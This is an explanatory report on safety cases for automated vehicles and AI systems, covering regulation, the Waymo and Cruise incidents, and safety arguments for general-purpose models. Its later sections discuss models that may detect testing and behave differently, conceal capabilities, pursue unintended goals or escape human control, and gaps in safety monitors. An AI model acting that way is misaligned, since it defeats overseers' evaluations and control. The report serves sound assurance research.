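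A frozen model still needs monitoring. Under the 2024 guidance, the applicant decides which data to record and uses them for a continuous safety assessment. The applicant also sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold, and looks for trends that might reduce the safety margin. For example, the self-taxiing aircraft's network might gradually fail more often to estimate position correctly on worn markings. The airline would record this trend, but the network would not adapt until engineers had trained and assessed a new version.

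ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies ideas from two older standards to AI components in road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals mainly with faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that are unsafe even when nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the component's safety requirements, the quality of its training data, testing, the assurance argument and measures during operation. It is not a law, and a manufacturer can follow it without any authority reviewing the result. It is mainly useful for giving companies and reviewers a shared account of what evidence about a learned component should include. UL 4600 does the same for the whole product.

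### Is the public part of an experiment?

As regulators rely more on monitoring, they depend more on evidence from people who never agreed to provide it, a criticism Eriksson (2026) makes of EU Regulation 2022/1426 in *A Laboratory on the Road*. He argues that nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how an automated vehicle will behave in real conditions. Regulators have responded by limiting where it may drive, testing the whole system's behaviour instead of its parts, and extending the assessment to public roads and vehicles already on sale. As a result, testing and deployment are not clearly separated. Eriksson concludes that type approval leaves the uncertainties unresolved, and that the public have become subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory".

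The statistics support much of this description. Road tests before approval are too short to establish how deadly a vehicle is, so some uncertainty about deaths will always remain. That uncertainty alone doesn't make approval a mistake, because waiting for certainty would keep every automated vehicle out of service, even one that would prevent many deaths. Monitoring after approval helps protect people by making it more likely that a risk the tests couldn't settle will be discovered.

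Eriksson's comparison is a stronger criticism when applied to how the experiment is run. A responsible trial of a risky treatment limits the number of participants, has rules for stopping early, and lets people outside the company see the results. For cars, a regulator could similarly ask for a small first fleet, thresholds that trigger a restriction, and independent review before expansion. Koopman and Wagner's conditions for deploying a car under uncertainty cover some of this, including the duty to act on near misses. Pedestrians still can't refuse to take part, so the case for publishing the results is stronger than in a trial of volunteers.

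### Approval on secret evidence

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving and then urged the rest of the EU to accept it. Despite its name, the system requires the driver's constant attention, so it counts as driver assistance. The new UN instruments do not cover driver assistance, but the dispute over the approval is relevant to safety cases because it concerns who may see the evidence.

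Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, report for Reuters that RDW would not publicly explain how it had evaluated the system or why it considered the system safe. Emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. Reuters had also reported that Tesla gave RDW and other European regulators inflated U.S. safety figures.

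RDW replied that publication would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. It also said it had not relied on the company's statistics and had done its own "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads. But RDW did not specify how it had measured performance or safety, so outsiders cannot check whether its tests were more reliable than Tesla's inflated figures. Legal experts told Reuters that the authority was withholding far too much.

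An authority can publish a safety case's main claims, operating conditions, test methods, number of failures and thresholds for intervention, and still reasonably withhold any software designs, supplier contracts and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. SMIRK's developers published their entire safety case, although they had no product to protect. Mutual recognition makes disclosure more important, because people in other countries have to rely on a review that their own government did not carry out. Without the claims and thresholds, a fire department or researcher who records repeated failures cannot tell whether the failures contradict the argument behind the approval.

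## Do dynamic safety cases work in practice?

Whether dynamic safety cases work in practice depends on whether safety cases of any kind make systems safer, whether updating them with operational data adds any benefit, and whether companies update them. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders have little evidence on any of these questions, and much of the published evidence comes from failures.

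### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found in *Safety Cases* that almost nobody has studied this question seriously. All three work on safety cases at the University of York, so they had no obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. They report that the main earlier review relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They call accounts of successful projects "little more than detailed anecdotes".

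A safety case is best judged against other uses of the same money. A company could instead follow a detailed standard for its industry, which some researchers think is the better choice. To test this directly, two teams would have to build the same system, one with a safety case and one without. Senior managers are unlikely to pay for that, and even if they did, researchers might wait decades for enough accidents to compare.

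Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to start by setting out rival explanations of how a safety case could change what engineers do, including unfavourable ones, and then look for observations that distinguish between them. Writing the argument by hand may help engineers understand their system, in which case software that updates the argument automatically could save work but lose much of the benefit. If the benefit comes from noticing false claims early, automation should increase it. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

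### The Nimrod safety case

The failure that critics cite most often is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006. The aircraft caught fire shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that BAE had handed the work over with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

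Haddon-Cave also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if BAE and the others responsible had prepared the safety case with proper care. Supporters can therefore cite the Nimrod too, as an accident that a careful safety case would have prevented. But we can't infer from one accident how often companies take proper care. If many do the work badly, safety cases are less useful in practice than the best examples suggest.

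The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that the method encourages people to collect only favourable evidence. Hawkins agrees that this is a risk and proposes a better process instead of new notations or tools. The process includes the search for defeaters, independent review at several points, and monitoring and updates once the system is in use. He also keeps the argument about hazards separate from the argument about the quality of the evidence, because mixing them can hide the main dangers.

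These are sensible answers to what went wrong with the Nimrod, but Hawkins illustrates them with a simplified insulin pump and does not test whether teams that follow the process find more hazards. Independent review also depends on reviewers doing their job. Haddon-Cave criticised the company QinetiQ, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, for approving BAE's work without checking it properly.

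### What researchers have built and measured

There is even less evidence about dynamic safety cases. Kodama and colleagues built a continuous assurance argument for a level 4 automated vehicle, which needs no human driver within its operational design domain. Such an example can show that engineers can build the argument, but showing that it makes a vehicle safer would require a comparison. Buysse and colleagues, who studied collaborative robots, found few practical applications.

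Most experiments have tested whether the calculations behave as intended. Herd and Heinemann used a driving simulator, *CUBICS* used recorded images, and Calinescu and colleagues simulated an underwater vehicle. None of them compared accidents, near misses or costs between teams with and without a dynamic safety case.

Accidents are too rare for most companies to make that comparison, but response times are easier to measure. A dynamic safety case that works should shorten the time between the first event that contradicts a claim and the corrective action. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has had to give regulators dated accounts of several such events.

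### Waymo's published method

Waymo (2020) described how it decides whether its cars are ready for the road. It judges the driving software on how well it avoids crashes, completes trips without a driver and obeys traffic rules. Each "readiness determination" applies to one configuration of the system in one set of operating conditions. After a release, a field safety programme collects reports of possible problems from sources including employees, passengers and the public. A Safety Board of senior executives resolves the issues that reach it.

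In 2023, Favarò and other Waymo researchers published the company's approach to safety cases in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. Under this approach, confidence continues to develop after deployment, which, as described, closely resembles the outer loop of a dynamic safety case. Waymo has not published the full case, so outsiders don't know its exact claims or thresholds. The dates in the two episodes below are public, but the claims are inferred from the company's stated aim of obeying traffic rules.

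### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. The claim at issue is that Waymo's cars stop and stay stopped.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now drive on because its software classified it as blocking the bus. The existing feature had not caused this problem until the new prediction method changed its inputs.

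On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued while the stop arm was still out. The company only later identified this as the first known case. According to Michigan Public (2025), an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of another car passing a bus that month. NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October because of media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November.

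The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras, and by early December it had counted 20 illegal passes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, but not every pass leads to a citation. The district's count starts in the first week of classes in August, before most cars had the new software. If any of the passes happened that early, the new software was probably not the only cause.

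Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, but the district recorded five more violations after that (School Bus Fleet). Some may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop driving for about eight hours a day, in the morning and afternoon (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). Waymo declined. It believed that the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). To check this, an outsider would need to know how often the cars had met a stopped bus.

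The fix did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board describes the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles, with human drivers, also passed the bus.

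The repaired software may have worked as intended that morning, but the claim that the car stays stopped was still false because it also depended on the remote assistant. In a GSN diagram, the engineers would have repaired one sub-goal and left another unsupported, possibly one they had never written down.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the car illegally passing the bus and the police to act on it.

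### Entering closed freeway lanes

The second claim is that the cars recognise closed freeway lanes and stay out of them. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times in April 2026. Waymo began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

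On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo again restricted freeway driving the next day. It concluded that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A software update improved recognition of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

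*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between 1 October and 6 November. Three more followed on 9 November. The next day, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the repeated entries into closed lanes an "imminent hazard" because the zones contained workers and equipment, and said the ban would last until Waymo showed it had corrected the problem (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

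Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall, for 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

| | School buses | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim contradicted (inferred) | The car stays stopped while the bus has its signals on | The car does not enter a closed lane |
| First event in the recall report | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 |
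| Who noticed or acted | Waymo's monitoring, a television station, a school district and NHTSA | Waymo in the spring, California's regulator in November |
| First fleet-wide action | Software fix from 5 November, after 44 days | Freeway restrictions, after at least 9 days |
| Remedy on every affected car | 17 November, after 56 days | 29 June, after 79 days |
| What happened next | More passes, and a new federal inquiry in November 2026 | Eleven more incidents, a state ban and another recall |

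Waymo took one day to restrict driving in May, but finding and installing a remedy took weeks. In the autumn, however, the nationwide halt came only after California's order. If Waymo had set a rule in June to leave the freeways after, say, two closed-lane entries in a month, it would have had to stop before the three cars entered the closure on 9 November. It may have had a different threshold, or judged the rate per mile acceptable.

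In both episodes, the remedy addressed the causes engineers had found, and the broader claim then failed again. One of Ratiu and colleagues' meta-SPIs would flag this pattern. Engineers who get such a warning should refine the latest fix and also look for other ways the broader claim could fail.

Recall dates are a poor measure of these response times, because Waymo can update its cars before it files a recall. Its other November recall involved officers directing traffic by hand and followed a collision. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November, about two weeks before the filing, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

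The public record gives the dates, the number of cars, and Waymo's account of the causes. It does not show whether an event breached a safety performance indicator or whether anyone revised the safety case afterwards. Ordinary incident management could have produced the same timeline. The two episodes therefore show how well Waymo's whole safety process corrected false claims, but not how much its safety case contributed.

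### Can a good crash record hide a false claim?

Waymo's overall crash record looks very good. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

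These figures can be right even if a specific claim is false. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, a reduction of 82%. The eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no injuries, so they would add nothing to the total. Even if each had injured a road worker, the total would have risen to 191 and the reduction would still have been about 81%.

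The absence of collisions in the school-bus events is also weak evidence of safety. If cars pass 20 stopped buses without hitting anyone, the zero-failure rule excludes, with 95% confidence, only collision probabilities above about 14% per pass. A risk close to that would be unacceptable for children crossing a road. The true risk is probably far lower, partly because the cars can still detect a child and brake, but that conclusion rests on the cars' design rather than on the 20 passes.

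The overall record still matters in deciding how far a restriction should go. If Waymo withdrew every car and its passengers switched to human drivers, injuries might increase. Evidence about closed freeway lanes justifies keeping the cars off freeways, and California's order did that without stopping them in cities. Similarly, the Austin district's request covered only the hours when children travel to and from school. In WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025), the district's police chief says Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

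A comparison with human drivers doesn't settle that disagreement. A car can pass stopped school buses less often than people do and still not meet the standard of staying stopped for them. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. A company should state in its safety case which standard it has promised to meet, because different evidence would refute each claim.

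### When the evidence stays inside the company

Even a well-designed indicator can't help a regulator who doesn't receive the data. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, so the dragging contradicted any claim that it was a safe response to a collision.

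Cruise had this evidence within hours. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's 2024 report to Cruise's board, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's regulators the next day. Staff relied on the full video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud, but internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's first written crash report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

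California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

Cruise changed how its cars respond after a collision, but that didn't settle whether the regulator could rely on the company's account of the next crash. A duty to report crashes is of limited use if the company can leave out important facts, and it doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In Austin, the school district could check Waymo's assurances against footage from its own cameras. California's regulators had no comparable recording of the Cruise crash, so they depended on the company and on what another agency happened to tell them.

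## Do the methods hold for foundation models?

A pedestrian detector has one task, so engineers can write down what it must find and how often it may fail. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or driving a car. Nobody has a full list of what it can do, and its developers discover some of its abilities only after training.

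Autonomous vehicles, drones and robots increasingly include foundation models. In driving, the main example is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language and outputs driving actions, often with an explanation in words. Two research systems of this kind, SimLingo and LMDrive, drive in the CARLA simulator.

### Cars that take instructions

A car that follows passengers' instructions has a hazard that the campus shuttle doesn't, because a passenger can ask for something dangerous. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that reverses on request without checking what is behind it. They developed GSN patterns for instruction-following cars and used them to write a safety case for SimLingo.

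The work on SimLingo began with the usual hazard analysis for road vehicles, in which engineers list a system's functions, consider what happens if each one fails in each driving situation, and rate the danger. The analysis covered five functions, including commenting on the driving and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing. It was then extended with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car obeys a harmless instruction. This led to two patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions in each situation and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

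The claim about accepting instructions is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the other claim perfectly. Yu and colleagues justify it by the simulator's scoring, which penalises a car that fails to reach its destination. A better reason on a real road is that a car can also cause harm by ignoring a request to pull over for someone who is ill.

Evidence for these claims is hard to collect. "Go now" is harmless at an empty junction and dangerous when a child is on the crossing, so testers have to label each combination of instruction and scene. If a car rejected all 300 dangerous instructions in a test, the zero-failure rule would give 95% confidence that it wrongly accepts at most 1% of such instructions. Testing each of the nine situations to that standard would take 2,700 instructions. The limit would apply only to instructions like those tested, and a passenger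 may use slang or say "turn here" where there are two turnings.

Explanations create another hazard. If the car says it is slowing for a cyclist when it is really slowing for a parked van, passengers will believe it has seen the cyclist. The hazard analysis includes this commentary as a function, but neither pattern contains a claim that explanations match actions. Yu and colleagues leave explainability to future work, along with ambiguous and adversarial instructions. Until someone fills this gap, engineers shouldn't use the car's explanations as evidence of why it acted. They can check an explanation in a simulator by removing the cyclist and seeing whether the car still slows.

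Yu and colleagues have applied the patterns to one system, which uses one camera and drives only in simulation. They have not tested whether the patterns help engineers find more hazards.

### Keeping the model away from the controls

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, takes a different approach from SimLingo's. Foundation models would help interpret the scene and suggest plans but would not directly control the vehicle. They would help build a symbolic world model, an explicit record of the objects around the vehicle, their positions and their movements. Conventional software can read and check such a record, but not a network's internal values.

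Each learned component would also have a contract stating when it should be reliable and what its outputs mean. The campus shuttle's detector, for example, would report a pedestrian's position, its uncertainty, how long the report remains valid and the conditions under which it holds. If fog fell outside those conditions, the detector would have to report "unknown" instead of an empty road. Engineers would use the same world model and contracts to generate tests, prove properties of the planning software and derive runtime monitors. If a monitor found a violation, a verified controller would take over, as in the Simplex design.

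Many of the parts already exist. Engineers have used Simplex and component contracts for years, robots build maps that label objects, and researchers have derived statistical limits on some perception errors. The proposal would connect these parts so that tests, proofs and monitors support one argument. The agenda lists the main unsolved problems as writing adequate specifications, showing that the world model accurately represents the real scene, combining different kinds of evidence, and certifying a system throughout its life.

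Faithfulness is probably the hardest of these for a driverless car. If the network misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian will be absent from the world model. A proof that the planner avoids every pedestrian in the model would still be valid, but the car could hit the one it missed. According to the agenda, perception errors carry over into the world model, and engineers should not treat the model as unquestionable truth.

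The approach also requires a world model and a separate planner, a design that many developers of driving models have abandoned. A model that goes straight from images to actions has no world model for engineers to inspect. Its manufacturer could still add a verified safety layer, but could not use proofs about a separate planner. The architecture therefore determines how much of the safety argument can rest on proof rather than testing.

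The agenda also proposes using foundation models to assist engineers. A language model can draft specifications from written requirements or suggest missing assumptions, and conventional tools can check the drafts for contradictions. But a draft can be consistent and still leave out a requirement, so someone who knows the system still has to read it.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Developers and researchers have also adopted safety cases for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. The main concerns here are catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. In an early proposal, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) gave sixteen example arguments and rated each on how practical it was, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems.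 None received full marks on all three.

The simplest argument is that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, considered such arguments sufficient for the models of the time, because those models couldn't cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. The argument no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough, so a developer who relies on it needs to know when that happens.

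Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this research for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it worked in tests. In one published argument, they found evidence attached directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning to connect the two. They also point out that the usual justification for borrowing safety cases is their success in older industries. That fails if developers borrow the name without the methods. Habli's own earlier review also weakens the justification, since it found little good evidence that safety cases had made those industries safer.

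Three proposals try to make the argument for a general-purpose model more complete or easier to update.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, comes closest to the methods for vehicles. It combines safety performance indicators with an argument that software can check for consistency with the current system, both of which are ideas from autonomous driving. When the model changes or an indicator crosses its threshold, software identifies the affected claims and people decide how to revise them. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack because it failed the relevant tests. If a new software tool lets the same model pass them, the claim is false even though nobody retrained the model. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on an argument about cyber capabilities but did not try to establish that the initial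 argument was correct, so the system could keep updating an argument that was flawed from the start.

The University of York's *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, addresses the initial argument, which it says must be balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). This means weighing safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, connecting the social and technical reasons for accepting a system, and following established safety practice. It uses AMLAS for components with a narrow task and adds an argument about the unexpected abilities of general-purpose models. Most importantly, the top claim concerns a whole system in a particular setting. If a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, the claim has to cover whether a doctor would notice that a summary omits an allergy, which the model's developer can't determine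 alone.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and four patterns for common difficulties: abilities that developers discover after training, tasks with no agreed right answer, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. The paper illustrates the method with a government system that evaluates bids for contracts.

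Where there is no right answer, their pattern compares the system with whatever it replaces. This is practical, but the existing process may never have been assessed for safety. If human evaluators overlook one conflict of interest in twenty, an AI system that does the same counts as "no worse", although nobody has decided whether that rate is acceptable.

Lee and colleagues also point out that a system's owner often doesn't control the model inside it. A supplier may update a language model without telling its customers. A monitor that reports unapproved software versions, like the one Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest for cars, would miss such an update. The owner could run a fixed set of questions every day and investigate when the answers change, although this would reveal only changes that affect the answers to those questions.

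### Which assumptions still hold?

The methods for vehicles usually assume that engineers can define where a system operates, count its failures and give it a safe fallback. These assumptions hold less well as a model's range of uses grows.

| Assumption | Pedestrian detector | Driving model that takes instructions | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded operating domain | Engineers list the roads, speeds and weather | They can limit the roads, but not what passengers say | Users choose the tasks, and new tools can add abilities |
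| Countable failures | Missed pedestrians, if someone labels the images | Collisions and wrongly accepted instructions, if someone labels the context | Wrong answers to questions with known answers, but not hidden goals |
| Known safe fallback | Braking, in many situations | Braking, in many situations | Refusing or shutting down, which cannot undo earlier harm |

A company can restore part of the first assumption by restricting how it uses the model. The hospital's language model could accept only patients' notes and produce only summaries, which gives engineers a domain they can test. The developer of the underlying model can't restrict every customer's use this way, so its own safety case has to cover a much wider range of uses.

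Counting failures is a deeper problem. If a software agent completes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, the zero-failure rule excludes rates above 1 in 1,000 for similar tasks. That would be poor evidence for a model that performs a million tasks a day, because even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean ten serious failures a day. Much longer records might not help, because the rule works only if test results represent behaviour in use. Some general-purpose models, unlike a pedestrian detector, can recognise when they are being tested. If they behave differently as a result, a larger test gives a more precise estimate of their failure rate in tests, but not in use.

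Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned to do well on them in training. She also worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' safety claims before the companies make claims that anyone could clearly prove false.

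Shutting down a model as a fallback stops further actions but doesn't recall messages it has sent or restore data it has deleted. The safety case therefore has to distinguish reversible from irreversible harm. A monitor that reviews the model's actions afterwards may be adequate for reversible harm, but for irreversible harm the check has to come before the action.

### An outside review of Anthropic's argument

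Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the AI company published in August, contains one of the most detailed arguments of this kind. One part concludes that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It supports this conclusion with eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities that they could conceal, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some of the misalignment it doesn't know about. Another claim is that the company has considered enough ways for harm to occur, which is comparable to a carmaker's claim that its hazard list is sufficient.

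In a report, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It states two of the four supporting claims only as "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately strong reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness.

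An invented example shows how much independence between the checks matters. Suppose the chance of misalignment is initially 50%, and each of the four checks always passes an aligned model but also passes a misaligned one a third of the time. If the checks are independent, passing all four reduces the chance of misalignment to about 1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a common flaw, such as models detecting that they are being tested, that would let a misaligned model pass every check. Passing all four then leaves a 10% chance of misalignment. Anthropic lists the possibility that models detect tests more often than the company believes among the argument's limitations.

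METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and the training meant to prevent misalignment. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

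In safety-case terms, the reviewers accepted the top claim but rejected much of the argument for it. This is a serious criticism even though the claim may be true. If Anthropic's methods would have produced the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model, the result is weak evidence about this one. The claim then depends mostly on the model's limited capability, the kind of argument that AISI considered sufficient only while models' capabilities remain limited.

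Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, without access to the underlying data, so they could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence it cited but could not check most of that evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it removed nothing.

METR had much greater access when it examined a different part of the same report, on the risk of AI dangerously speeding up research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim about the same kind of risk.

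An early-warning threshold has much the same purpose as a safety performance indicator, and it can trigger an agreed response only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer distinguish well between models, because the models score too highly. An indicator at the top of its scale can't show a further rise, so the company needs harder tests to serve as a warning.

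The same post reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August. The company revises its conclusions about twice a year, but some of its claims could be checked much more often. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons, which had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It is possible to count how much of the traffic a classifier should cover it is actually running on, so an automatic daily check could have found the gap within a day or two.
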